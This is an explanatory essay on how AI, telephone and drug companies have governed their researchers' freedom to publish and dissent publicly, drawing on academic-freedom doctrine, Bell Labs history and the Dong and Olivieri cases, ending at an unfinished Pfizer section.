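# How companies let AI researchers disagree with them in public: publication rules, speaking policies and their effects

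## What does it mean for a company's researchers to dissent freely?

Companies that build artificial intelligence set rules on what their researchers may publish and what they may say about the company in public. Some of these rules are terms of an employment contract, and others are policies that management can usually change at will. Together they determine how far a researcher can go in public dissent, which means openly disagreeing with a position or decision of the employer, under the researcher's own name and while still employed there.

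Telephone and drug companies faced the same question in the twentieth century, and it became pressing for AI companies in the autumn of 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described researchers at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), its rival Anthropic and Google who had signed public letters at pivotal moments. Some had challenged company strategy online and, by their own account, helped move OpenAI towards accepting regulation. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026), the three disputed this in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues, meaning that they would stay silent out of fear of the consequences, without being ordered to.

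Curi notes that many AI companies began as research labs whose scientific culture valued openness. That culture came largely from universities, which have a written doctrine for it.

### Academic freedom, and where it stops

Academic freedom is the recognised right of scholars to choose questions, publish results and speak as citizens without being punished by their employer. Its American form grew partly out of a dispute over corporate influence. In 1915 the University of Pennsylvania dismissed the economist Scott Nearing, who had campaigned against child labour. Many firms represented by the university's trustees relied on it. Callender writes in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that the newly founded American Association of University Professors (AAUP) investigated, decided that the university had violated Nearing's academic freedom, and issued a declaration of principles the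 same year.

The AAUP later negotiated a shorter text with an association of colleges, the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940). Under it, teachers have full freedom to do research and publish the results, so long as they do their other work, but research for money requires an understanding with the university. They may discuss their subject freely in the classroom. When they speak or write as citizens, the university should not censor or discipline them, but they should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they do not speak for the institution. Under a later interpretation, a university may dismiss someone over such speech only if the opinion clearly demonstrates that the person is unfit to serve.

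The 1940 Statement also sets out a procedure for dismissing tenured professors, which provides much of its protection. Where the facts are in dispute, the university should put the charges in writing and hold a hearing with a full record. If possible, both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case, so that colleagues help judge whether the speaker went too far.

None of this binds a private employer by default. The 1940 Statement covers researchers who don't teach, but only if they belong to an academic institution. It is an agreement among educational associations, and no AI company is a party to it. The US Constitution doesn't protect company researchers' speech from their employers either, because it protects liberty only against government action, as the James G. Martin Center, a think tank on higher education, points out. Unless a statute or contract provides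 otherwise, a company can discipline its staff for criticism.

Universities and companies also differ in principle. The AAUP's 1915 declaration made the professor responsible "primarily to the public itself, and to the judgment of his own profession". In *Versions of Academic Freedom*, the literary scholar Stanley Fish explains this idea as a contrast between a vocation and a job. A job rests on an agreement between worker and boss, and the boss may punish a worker who breaks it. Fish himself thinks that professors have a job too, and deserve only the latitude it requires. His reasoning applies to companies better than the idea of a vocation does. Someone hired to find out whether a firm's systems are dangerous needs the freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions. Justifying the freedom to tell the public about them also requires something like the duty to the public that the 1915 declaration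 placed on universities.

Callender divides the freedom to research into four choices: topic, method, conclusions, and whether to publish. An employer can assign the topic and make the final decision on publication while leaving method and conclusions entirely to the scientist. Universities are not fully independent of companies in this field either. Kirkham (2022) observes in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that large technology companies regularly sponsor the main computer science conferences.

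### The instruments a company can use

The firmest protection is a promise in the employment contract, for instance that the company will not discipline staff for opinions they express as private individuals. Both sides agree to it at hiring, and the company cannot withdraw it without the employee's consent. An employee who thinks the company has broken the promise can go to court or arbitration, but those who win are more likely to get money than their job back.

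Publication review is the procedure by which a company approves, changes, delays or blocks a paper before it appears. Managers and lawyers typically decide, sometimes with senior scientists. They may object that the paper gives away a trade secret or an invention the company wants to patent, that the science is weak, that the results could help someone do harm, or that the paper embarrasses the firm. They may also impose an embargo, which delays an otherwise acceptable paper for a fixed period. The essay *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers* describes a range of possible rules, from letting researchers release anything that contains nothing confidential to letting the company stop any paper when that suits its interests. The essay calls the strictest rule the de facto policy at many companies. The motive is often commercial. The Logic reported that ServiceNow, a business software company,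 is less likely to publish on technology it is building into products, and that it replaces its own datasets with public ones when it does publish.

If a company refuses a paper, its author can revise it or appeal to someone more senior, but the appeal stays inside the company unless the policy provides for an independent reviewer. Review also affects how well readers can judge the papers that pass, because they cannot see the ones that failed. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she was forced out, has argued in remarks published by MIT Sloan that once a company censors research, what it publishes becomes "more like propaganda".

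A speaking policy covers social media posts, interviews, talks and open letters. Communications staff or lawyers usually apply it, out of concern that the public may take an employee's opinion for the company's, or that the statement will damage relations with customers or governments. A source close to the Trump administration described such damage to Curi, saying that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A common compromise is the personal-capacity statement, which the speaker labels as their own view and not the employer's, much as the 1940 Statement asks of professors.

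If a company tells an employee to keep quiet, the employee can comply, or speak and take a risk that is greater for some than for others. Curi calls the posting policies at the leading AI companies "largely freewheeling" and connects them with the scarcity of top researchers, who are very hard to replace. Pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars. This scarcity gives researchers bargaining power, but they lose it if the labour market weakens, and an ordinary engineer may never have had it.

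Two often confused contract terms can restrict what researchers say in public. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's non-public information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism uses only public information. The company drafts both terms and chooses when to invoke them, and both can still apply after the employee leaves. An employee can ask for a waiver or contest a term in court, and the law overrides such terms for some reports of wrongdoing.

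Many staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a challenge by one engineer, Sofia Liguori, helped lead Google to drop the restriction for former staff. It is doubtful that a court would enforce the clause, but one employee told the *Post* that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people".

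Finally, a company can offer an internal channel, such as a hotline, an ombudsman or a forum where staff question executives. Management normally decides what to do with a concern, so the people who made a decision may also judge the objection to it. Evidence on how such channels perform comes mostly from government. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, examined channels for policy disagreement in six US federal agencies. Many employees called them a waste of time and feared retaliation, though some users reported no reprisals. There were few public cases in which a channel had changed a policy. The expectation that nothing will change may deter people more than fear of retaliation does. When a federal board surveyed government employees around 1981 about reporting wrongdoing, about 80 percent named the prospect of having an effect among their two main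 motives, and about 40 percent named protection from retaliation.

### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaking and resignation

That survey appears in Near and Miceli's 1985 article, *Organizational Dissidence*, which Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner considers the source of perhaps the most frequently used definition of whistleblowing. Under this definition, whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. Following the sociologist Max Weber, the article counts an action as legitimate if members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to take it. An employee who tries to change a legitimate action is not blowing the whistle, and Near and Miceli leave that case aside as "some other form of dissidence".

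Most public dissent in AI companies belongs in that leftover category. A company has the authority to choose a release date or lobby against a bill, even if a researcher thinks it unwise. The distinction matters legally because, as Kumar and Santoro note in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, the law usually protects whistleblowers who report breaches of a law, rule or regulation, or comparably serious misconduct. Such a report is usually a protected disclosure only if the employee makes it to certain recipients. A researcher who merely disagrees has to rely on whatever protection the employer has granted.

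The line between dissent and whistleblowing is blurred. Near and Miceli concede that whether a practice is illegitimate depends on who is judging it, and a researcher who believes that a product launch endangers the public may well call it immoral.

Leaking means passing on confidential material without permission, usually anonymously, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing. It can overlap with whistleblowing. Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* reproduces a list of ways to blow the whistle that includes leaking evidence to the media. Public dissent differs from leaking because dissenters give their names and need not reveal anything confidential.

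In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguishes exit, which means leaving an organisation that has gone wrong, from voice, which means speaking up to repair it. A person who resigns in protest can do both. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed the company's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside, appealed to senior figures, and left after Google signed (Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed then endorsed the criticism, Curi reports. Coxon combined exit with voice, while the colleagues dissented publicly with their jobs still at stake. Hirschman's worry that the voice of those who remain grows weaker when the most valuable members leave applies here too.

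### One researcher, four statements

Suppose an AI company has all of these instruments except a contractual promise, and a researcher who tests its models wants to tell the public four things.

One example is a technical finding that the company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. This finding has to go through publication review. The researcher did the work as part of the job, so the company can hold the paper back, even though anyone could repeat the experiment on the public chatbot. If the company refuses to publish, the best hope of the result becoming public may be that an outsider happens to run the same test.

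The researcher also thinks that the next release is reckless. This is an opinion, so the speaking policy covers it, and a non-disparagement clause, if enforceable, could forbid the researcher from expressing it, even when it is labeled as a personal view. If the reasons come from internal tests, the confidentiality agreement may leave the researcher free to publish the conclusion but not the reasons, so readers must decide how much to trust the researcher without seeing the evidence.

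The speaking policy also covers support for a law that the employer opposes, but the case for allowing it is stronger. Arguing for a bill doesn't require inside information, and it is the kind of citizen's speech that the 1940 Statement protects in universities. Some jurisdictions also protect employees' political activity. Political criticism from staff can influence a company's leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, according to Curi. A company spokesperson, however, attributed OpenAI's policy positions to what it sees in its own technology.

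The last item is the unreleased model's score on an internal test of how well it can attack computer networks. The confidentiality agreement covers the score whether or not it makes the company look good, so posting it would be a leak, even under the researcher's own name. Sending it to a regulator might count as a protected disclosure if it revealed a breach of law or a serious danger. A professor would seldom be in this position, and some universities refuse classified research altogether because, as Callender explains, scholars cannot share, review or teach it.

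The score would let an outsider check whether the release is reckless. A company can let its researchers voice their opinions and still withhold the facts that would make those opinions persuasive.

### Why outsiders care

The companies that build the strongest AI systems hold much of the evidence about them. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see unreleased models, training records or internal incident reports unless a company shares them. One DeepMind employee said of staff speaking out that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms". Independent research cannot easily make up for this lack of access. Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research* noted that few other places in AI can fund research aimed at holding companies to account.

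On one view, letting researchers publish and disagree freely improves public debate about AI safety, because it gives legislators and the public results and expert judgements they could not get elsewhere. It also puts pressure on executives, who must answer critics they cannot dismiss as ignorant and may not be able to replace.

The opposing view is that such freedom mostly serves as legitimation, a way to gain public trust whether or not it changes what the company does. The company gets credit for employing visible critics but can still block their papers, withhold evidence and dismiss them, so the public mostly hears dissent the company is willing to tolerate.

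## How free were scientists at Bell Labs?

Bell Labs (formally Bell Telephone Laboratories) was the research and development arm of AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. AT&T set up the lab in 1925 and owned it jointly with its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric. Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor, several won Nobel Prizes, and the lab became a standard example of company research comparable to a university's. The physicist Robert Laughlin acknowledged that reputation in *Truth, Ownership, and Scientific Tradition*, a 2002 essay in Physics Today, but argued that recent events were sadder.

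Only a small part of the staff at Bell Labs did the science that made it famous. Noll (2015), who worked there as an engineer in the 1960s, writes in his memoir, *Memories*, that it had more than 14,000 staff in 1965. About 6 percent belonged to the Research Area, the division for long-term work. Most of the others developed equipment for the telephone network or the US military.

### From notebook to journal

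Former staff have described the stages of releasing a result in separate accounts, so the order given here is partly inferred. Each new employee signed a contract that came with a dollar bill and gave Bell Labs ownership of everything they invented, even outside working hours. Scientists recorded their data in bound, numbered notebooks, and a colleague had to read, witness and sign any entry that looked patentable.

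Scientists wrote up their work in internal reports called technical memoranda. Managers counted these in the yearly merit review, along with published papers, talks and patents, so scientists could expect publishing to help their salaries.

Before a paper went out, other people at Bell Labs checked the science. Giorgio Margaritondo, a physicist who worked there from 1975 to 1977 and published more than 20 journal articles in that time, remembers this review as "an unmitigated nightmare". In *Strict Internal Review May Curb Research Fraud* (2003), Margaritondo calls it much tougher than journal refereeing and argues that peers and the direct supervisor should do it, not upper management. In Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, also recalled that review was far more stringent there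 than at universities.

Patent attorneys also had an interest in when papers came out, because a company that publishes an invention before applying for a patent can lose its rights. Brinkman (2003), a former vice president of research at Bell Labs, recalls in *Integrity in Industrial Research* that the inventors of the transistor worried that physicists at Purdue University would beat them to it while Bell Labs was patenting the device. Researchers could reveal a result once the company had protected its rights, although Brinkman notes that companies keep detailed designs and manufacturing processes secret. In the 1960s one vice president, William Baker, was in charge of both the Research Area and the patent and legal staff, so a dispute between a scientist and a lawyer could end up with him.

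The author could then submit the paper to an outside journal. AT&T also had its own journal, *The Bell System Technical Journal*, which its Information Department had published since 1922.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers that Bell Labs delayed or refused. The evidence that it released science freely comes largely from memories, often those of people who loved working there. Margaritondo, for example, calls those years the happiest of his professional life. The accounts consistently describe a severe internal scientific check on whether a paper was right.

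### Why openness cost AT&T little

AT&T could pay for research with money from telephone bills. According to Noll, the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenue on research and development in the mid-1960s, and only about 0.3 percent on research itself. AT&T had no rival telephone company that could use Bell Labs papers to take away its customers. Noll, who considers AT&T "a benevolent monopoly", credits the monopoly with making long-term fundamental research possible.

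A 1956 legal settlement gave AT&T even less reason to keep its research secret. The US government had sued the company for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market, and the case ended in a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. The decree required AT&T to license all its existing patents without royalties and its future ones at reasonable rates, and it barred the company from businesses outside communications. AT&T could not go into paint, for example, so it had little reason to hide a Bell Labs chemist's discovery that was useful to a paint manufacturer.

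The publishing tradition predates the 1956 decree, however. In a 1952 talk, Ralph Bown, then the vice president for research, listed "freedom of publication" among the essentials of a great laboratory. He also wanted enough scientific fame to attract good people, a benefit a company gets from publishing whether or not it can use the patents.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on the patents that AT&T had to give away. They counted citations in later patents, over about five years according to AcaWiki's summary, and compared Bell's patents with exactly matched patents from other owners that the decree did not cover. The working-paper version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reported a 17 percent increase in citations and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. The increase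 lasted, but it appeared only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell still controlled the telephone network, so a newcomer with free patents had few customers for telephone equipment.

Citations are an imperfect measure because they miss inventions that nobody patents, but the result still helps us understand the effect of openness. Patents are public, so engineers elsewhere could already read how Bell's inventions worked before 1956, and they built more on them once they no longer had to pay. Some of the public benefit that people associate with Bell Labs came from this compulsory licensing, and AT&T would not have produced it just by letting its scientists publish.

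### How far the freedom reached

Baker, who ran research from 1955 to 1973, disliked hearing that his scientists had been free to do anything they liked. According to Noll, he would explain that management chose the research areas and directed them carefully, in a way that left researchers believing they had a great deal of freedom. Of the four choices Callender distinguishes, Bell Labs kept considerable control over topics and made the final decision on publication. Scientists had much more control over method and conclusions, since management expected them to do their own laboratory work and interpret their own data.

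AT&T also cared how Bell Labs looked to the public. In April 1965 Noll and a colleague, Bela Julesz, exhibited computer-generated pictures at a New York gallery. AT&T objected to Bell Labs producing art. The show went ahead, but those involved had to limit publicity about Bell Labs. Noll also helped design a videophone booth for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and someone at AT&T complained that the Bell System seal on its side implied that the company was operating in space, which the decree did not allow. Noll answered that John Pierce had approved the seal, which settled the matter.

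Pierce was a senior research manager who had been responsible for the Telstar communications satellite, and Noll guesses that AT&T wanted to avoid a conflict with him. People without such a protector could expect less tolerance. Noll remembers that someone put a homemade suggestion box on the wall outside the cafeteria. It disappeared quickly, and management "did not think it funny".

Pierce used his own freedom to attack a field in which Bell Labs was active. In October 1969 the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* printed his letter "Whither Speech Recognition?", about the effort to build machines that recognise spoken words. In the abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), he granted that the field had glamour and money but wrote that "results have been less glamorous". He suggested that people in the field ask themselves why they were working in it and what they could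 expect to accomplish.

Pierce's scientific argument concerned how much a listener contributes to hearing. Furui (2015), in a Japanese retrospective with the same title as the letter, summarises it with Pierce's example of a noisy train. A native English speaker can follow a conversation on the train that a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker is constantly guessing at the words. Pierce concluded that a machine could not recognise speech in general without something close to a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also called the research a deception and a waste of money that had yielded no solid knowledge. He likened the field's attraction to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" (quoted in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*).

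Furui writes that this judgement led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research. The work resumed some years later under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1988) reports that the work had by then produced systems with vocabularies of up to several hundred words. Furui's account is brief and was written more than four decades after the research stopped, so it does not establish how much the letter itself contributed to that decision and how much Pierce's authority inside the company would have led to it anyway.

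The letter was a kind of public dissent, but Pierce was a manager criticising other people's research, and the researchers, not Pierce, lost their topic. He also gave AT&T a reason to save money. A letter to the same journal from a junior speech researcher, calling management's decision short-sighted, would have been a better test of the company's tolerance.

### Missile defence

Bell Labs' military work put its scientists closer to public controversy. The company began studying defences against long-range missiles in 1955, according to its *ABM Research and Development at Bell Laboratories* (1975), and by 1970 it was the principal contractor for a system called Safeguard. The government wanted Safeguard to protect American missile silos and bomber bases, and to shield the country against a small Chinese attack. Many physicists thought the system was a mistake. Physics Today's *Activists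 Take ABM Fight To Congress, White House* reports that opponents visited members of Congress and marched to the White House during a 1969 meeting of the American Physical Society in Washington.

Executives at Bell Labs privately shared some of the protesters' doubts. On April 9, 1970, two of them, Julius Molnar and Brockway McMillan, told White House staff that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its missions. They said a few Soviet missiles could destroy the radars it depended on, and simple Chinese decoys could make the area it defended insignificantly small. They blamed delays, a change of mission halfway through, and the government's exaggeration of what the system could do.

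Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, passed this on to President Nixon in a secret memo, *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard* (1970). Neither Kissinger nor his aide Laurence Lynn was impressed by the arguments. Lynn pointed out that all of them had been public for at least a year, and suspected that Bell had other reasons for wanting to leave, such as rising costs or an undisclosed technical problem. But Kissinger called the arguments "potentially devastating" when they came from senior officials of the company building the system, and Lynn thought the programme could not survive if the public learned that these officials lacked confidence in it.

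Outsiders did not know that the builders agreed with the critics. Molnar or McMillan could have said so publicly without revealing classified details. Instead, the executives objected privately to the customer, while the company planned to finish its share of the work and withdraw gradually. There is no well-known case of Bell Labs staff speaking out against Safeguard as individuals, though some may have marched in 1969 without naming their employer.

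Bell Labs scientists publicly opposed a later missile-defence programme, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars". In 1986 a group of 14 scientists circulated a petition among staff at industrial and government laboratories, using a post office box in Murray Hill, New Jersey, where Bell Labs had its headquarters. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) wrote in *Open Letter to Congress* that a defence that could make nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and asked Congress to cut the programme back to exploratory research. Three of the sponsors then worked at Bell Labs. Pierre Hohenberg headed its theoretical physics department, Kenneth Thompson had co-written the Unix operating system, and Robert Wilson was a Nobel laureate who ran a research department.

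They signed in a personal capacity. The letter listed employers "for identification purposes only" and added that the views were not those of the institutions. It also committed them to less than a petition then circulating at universities, where 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged to do no research for the programme. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explained that laboratory staff seldom control where their money comes from, so for some of them such a pledge might amount to a promise to resign. Signing the letter still carried some risk for an employer with defence contracts. A Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, had told the Senate that he was not particularly interested in funding places where someone was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims".

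The petition is good evidence that eminent scientists at Bell Labs could oppose a government policy in public and use the company's name to identify themselves. It contains no criticism of AT&T.

### The company's own business

Criticism of AT&T itself is much harder to find. There is no well-known case of a serving Bell Labs researcher publicly attacking the company's prices or its treatment of competitors, or siding with the federal government in its attempts to break up the Bell System. Those attempts went on for decades, so a scientist with doubts about the monopoly would have had many chances to voice them.

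Fear is one possible reason, and another is that staff agreed with the company, as Noll largely did, or had little interest in telephone regulation. Some may have objected at meetings or in letters that historians have not looked for. Staff were able to organise. An independent employee organisation collected salary figures and published them every year, and in 1970 James West and James Mitchell founded the Association of Black Laboratory Employees, according to Morven Museum & Garden.

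Bell Labs is a poor precedent for the claim that a company can let its scientists attack its business in public without coming to harm, because there is no known case of AT&T having to decide how to respond to such an attack. The lack of cases does not prove that AT&T forbade or punished criticism.

### After the monopoly

The government's last antitrust case against the Bell System, begun in 1974, ended with AT&T giving up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. The new settlement replaced the 1956 decree and its licensing duties. In 1983 the magazine *Unix Review* ran an item headlined "Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much". Some Bell Labs scientists and engineers moved to a separate laboratory owned by the regional telephone companies. In 1996 AT&T spun off Lucent Technologies, which took the equipment business and the part of the organisation that kept the name Bell Laboratories.

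A few years after the break-up, Noll studied its effects for the National Science Foundation and found that budgets and staff numbers had so far held up well. But Noll also writes that the old freedom was hard to preserve on the same scale without the monopoly. Laughlin went further and argued that an industrial laboratory in a truly competitive market cannot do academic-style research at all, because a company cannot both expose knowledge to scrutiny and keep it to sell. Brinkman replied that patents allow a company to do both. But he thought very few companies had the revenue and the range of businesses to support broad research. He also conceded that by the end of his time there, most of Bell Labs' management was paying more attention to applied work.

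During those years Bell Labs released a series of fraudulent papers. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön reported spectacular results with organic materials, including superconductivity and molecule-sized transistors, but other laboratories could not reproduce them. In 2002 management appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). Schön had substituted data from one experiment for another and used mathematical functions instead of measurements. He had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. The numbered notebooks of the 1960s, in which a colleague signed each promising entry, would have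 made the fraud harder to hide.

Management had asked the committee about misconduct, data and scientific method, so the executive summary of its report covers Schön and his co-authors. It doesn't cover who inside the company approved the papers or what questions they had asked, and it isn't enough to determine whether commercial pressure weakened the review. Brinkman denied there was any such pressure, pointing out that Schön did most of the work in Germany while waiting for a visa. Margaritondo was sure that the reviewers of the 1970s would have stopped even one grossly fraudulent paper, and Rowell suspected that Bell Labs had forgotten or abandoned some of its old processes. But both were comparing the failure with their own best years, and referees at eight journals had also missed the fraud. Bell Labs later required its scientists to post every manuscript on an internal server for technical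 comments.

Managers had doubts about Schön's work before the scandal broke. A committee member's blog post, *May 28, 2002* (2012), described internal records of serious concern going back at least to the summer of 2001. Managers had urged Schön to help others reproduce his work before he announced anything new. Yet that autumn some of them praised one of his transistors in a company press release and to the business press. The committee member believed that they had deceived themselves rather than lied, but thought that science would have been better served if they had questioned Schön openly. Bell Labs scientists had long been used to correcting one another on physics, but the managers still did not voice their doubts about it in public while the company was celebrating.

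Whether Bell Labs scientists could publish their research is a separate question from whether they could publicly oppose company policy. AT&T risked little when a physicist published a finding about semiconductors, because it had usually filed for the patent already and no competitor could take its telephone customers. A physicist who argued in public for breaking up the Bell System would have threatened the income that paid for the laboratory. The two freedoms are harder to separate at AI companies, because a paper showing that a model is dangerous is also an argument against selling it.

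## What did drug research teach about the right to publish?

Drug companies fund much of the research on their own products, and some of their disputes with researchers have ended up in court, official inquiries and medical journals. Most of this evidence concerns outside investigators, the university and hospital staff who test drugs under contract, rather than the companies' own employees. A drug company cannot fire outside investigators, and their universities usually want the work published. Employees have neither advantage, so they would probably have had even more trouble publishing in cases where outside investigators struggled.

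The comparison is closer on the company's side. Drug and AI companies both pay for research that may damage their products, usually draft the agreement before anyone knows the result, and can afford more lawyers than the researcher can.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

Synthroid is a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland produces too little. It dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its manufacturer claimed that rival products were not equivalent. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) describes how the manufacturer, then Flint Laboratories, set out to prove this. In 1987 it approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had published a letter in 1986 favouring Synthroid and one other brand. Both sides expected Synthroid to be found superior.

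Under the contract Dong signed in May 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. She thought the clause was routine. University rules forbade it, but nobody in the administration reviewed the contract before she signed.

Patients with an underactive thyroid took Synthroid and three competing products in random order, each for at least six weeks, and the main investigators did not know which was which. By the end of 1990 Dong had sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. All four products were equivalent by the general criteria of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Dong and her colleagues calculated that replacing Synthroid with the others might save $356 million a year.

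Boots spent the next four years attacking the study, alleging scores of defects and complaining to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems, and an internal memo called the company's behaviour "harassment". Dong and six co-workers submitted the paper to the medical journal JAMA in April 1994. Five reviewers, some of them consultants to Boots, examined it. JAMA scheduled it for January 25, 1995, but Dong withdrew it on January 13.

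The university's first lawyer had told Dong that such contracts had never prevented publication, but a new one told her that because of the clause the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. The paper's senior author, a UCSF doctor named Greenspan, said the company had twice threatened to sue if sales of Synthroid suffered, but the company denied this. Boots was selling its drug business at the time, and publication could have hurt the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). The German company BASF bought the business that March for $1.4 billion.

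No judge decided whether the clause was valid. UCSF could have asked a court to rule on it before publication, but the researchers feared a long case and having to defend themselves alone afterwards. Rennie, a deputy editor of JAMA who was plainly on Dong's side, doubts that the company would have sued if the university had stood behind its staff, because a lawsuit would have brought such bad publicity.

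Meanwhile the company used the data that Dong could not publish. Gilbert Mayor, who had monitored the study for Boots, and two colleagues published a reanalysis in a journal where Mayor was an associate editor. The reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the people who had done the work.

The clause also weakened the response of Dong's profession. The American Thyroid Association debated sending the company, now called Knoll, a letter asking it to allow publication. Greenspan stayed away, partly because the clause forbade him from discussing the study, and members narrowly voted against sending the letter. Knoll provided more than 60 percent of the association's commercial sponsorship.

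The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. That November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by promoting Synthroid with a misleading study, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Later that month Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged, more than six years after Boots received the results. Knoll apologised for the obstruction but still rejected the conclusions.

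Synthroid users then brought a class action, which Knoll offered to settle for nearly $100 million, according to The Nation. That is less than a third of what Dong and her colleagues thought substitution could have saved in one year.

### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, treated patients with thalassemia, an inherited disease that requires regular transfusions. The transfusions load the body with iron, which eventually damages the heart and liver. The standard drug for removing the iron was so unpleasant that many patients skipped it, and Olivieri hoped a pill called deferiprone could replace it. The Canadian company Apotex agreed to sponsor trials of the pill.

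*The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry the Canadian Association of University Teachers later commissioned into what followed, reproduces the clause that Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed in April 1993. All information from the trial was to "remain secret and confidential" during the contract and for a year afterwards, except in submissions to regulators to get the drug approved. The investigators could publish nothing without Apotex's written approval. This broke no university rule, because since 1975 the University of Toronto had expressly allowed sponsors to ban publication for twelve months after a project ended if they had commercial rights to protect. The hospital's ethics board never reviewed the contract. It did approve the trial's protocol (the plan for how the trial would run), which encouraged the investigators to publish and gave Apotex only a right to review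 their papers.

Apotex also supported a second, longer-running trial. Its contract, signed in October 1995, had no confidentiality clause. Olivieri used data from this trial to identify both of the risks she later reported.

In early 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, which would let iron build up again. Apotex disagreed. The chair of the ethics board told her to inform the patients, and on May 20 she submitted revised consent forms. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. The CAUT inquiry found that Apotex had no contractual basis for its threats over the second trial's data, but that nobody seems to have realized this at the time. A researcher who receives a letter from a company's lawyers has to take it seriously before knowing whether its claims are valid.

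Olivieri told her patients anyway. In February 1997 she found signs that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and she told them about that too. That spring, on legal advice, she withdrew a conference presentation, but she reinstated it when she learned that an Apotex employee would present Koren's favourable analysis of the same trials there. Her full paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998, a little over two years after the first threat. The delay was much shorter than Dong's, largely because Olivieri was willing to defy the company and had lawyers from a doctors' mutual defence organisation.

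Neither the hospital nor the university gave Olivieri effective support until early 1999. In 1998 Apotex had agreed in principle to give the university $20 million and its teaching hospitals $10 million, which made it difficult for administrators to defend a critic of the company. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as director of its programme for inherited blood disorders, and told her and three supporters not to discuss their concerns in public. An agreement mediated by the university's president restored her authority within three weeks and promised her financial help if Apotex sued. Koren, meanwhile, had been sending anonymous letters that disparaged her and her supporters, which he denied until DNA evidence identified him.

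CAUT had helped Olivieri before it commissioned the inquiry, so there is reason for some caution about the findings. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, by the inquiry's members Thompson, Baird and Downie, later discussed decisions by three independent bodies and treated the outcome as Olivieri's exoneration.

Olivieri settled with the hospital and the university in November 2002, The Varsity's *Olivieri saga ends with deal* (2002) reported. Her dispute with Apotex, which began over a confidentiality clause, led to a settlement two years later that was meant to end defamation claims on both sides. Apotex was to pay her $800,000, and she was not to disparage the company or its drug, according to CAUT (2009). In 2008 she was still trying to enforce the settlement. CAUT's *Apotex Inc. a Corporation Above the Courts* recounts that Apotex accused her of disparagement in a new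 lawsuit, and that it appealed when a judge ordered it to carry out the settlement.

Other researchers have disputed her findings about deferiprone, and the FDA approved the drug in 2011. She had a claim to speak whether or not she was right, because patients deciding whether to keep taking an experimental drug needed to know that the doctor running the trial thought she had found a danger, and other scientists needed to see the finding to check it.

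### A critic inside Pfizer

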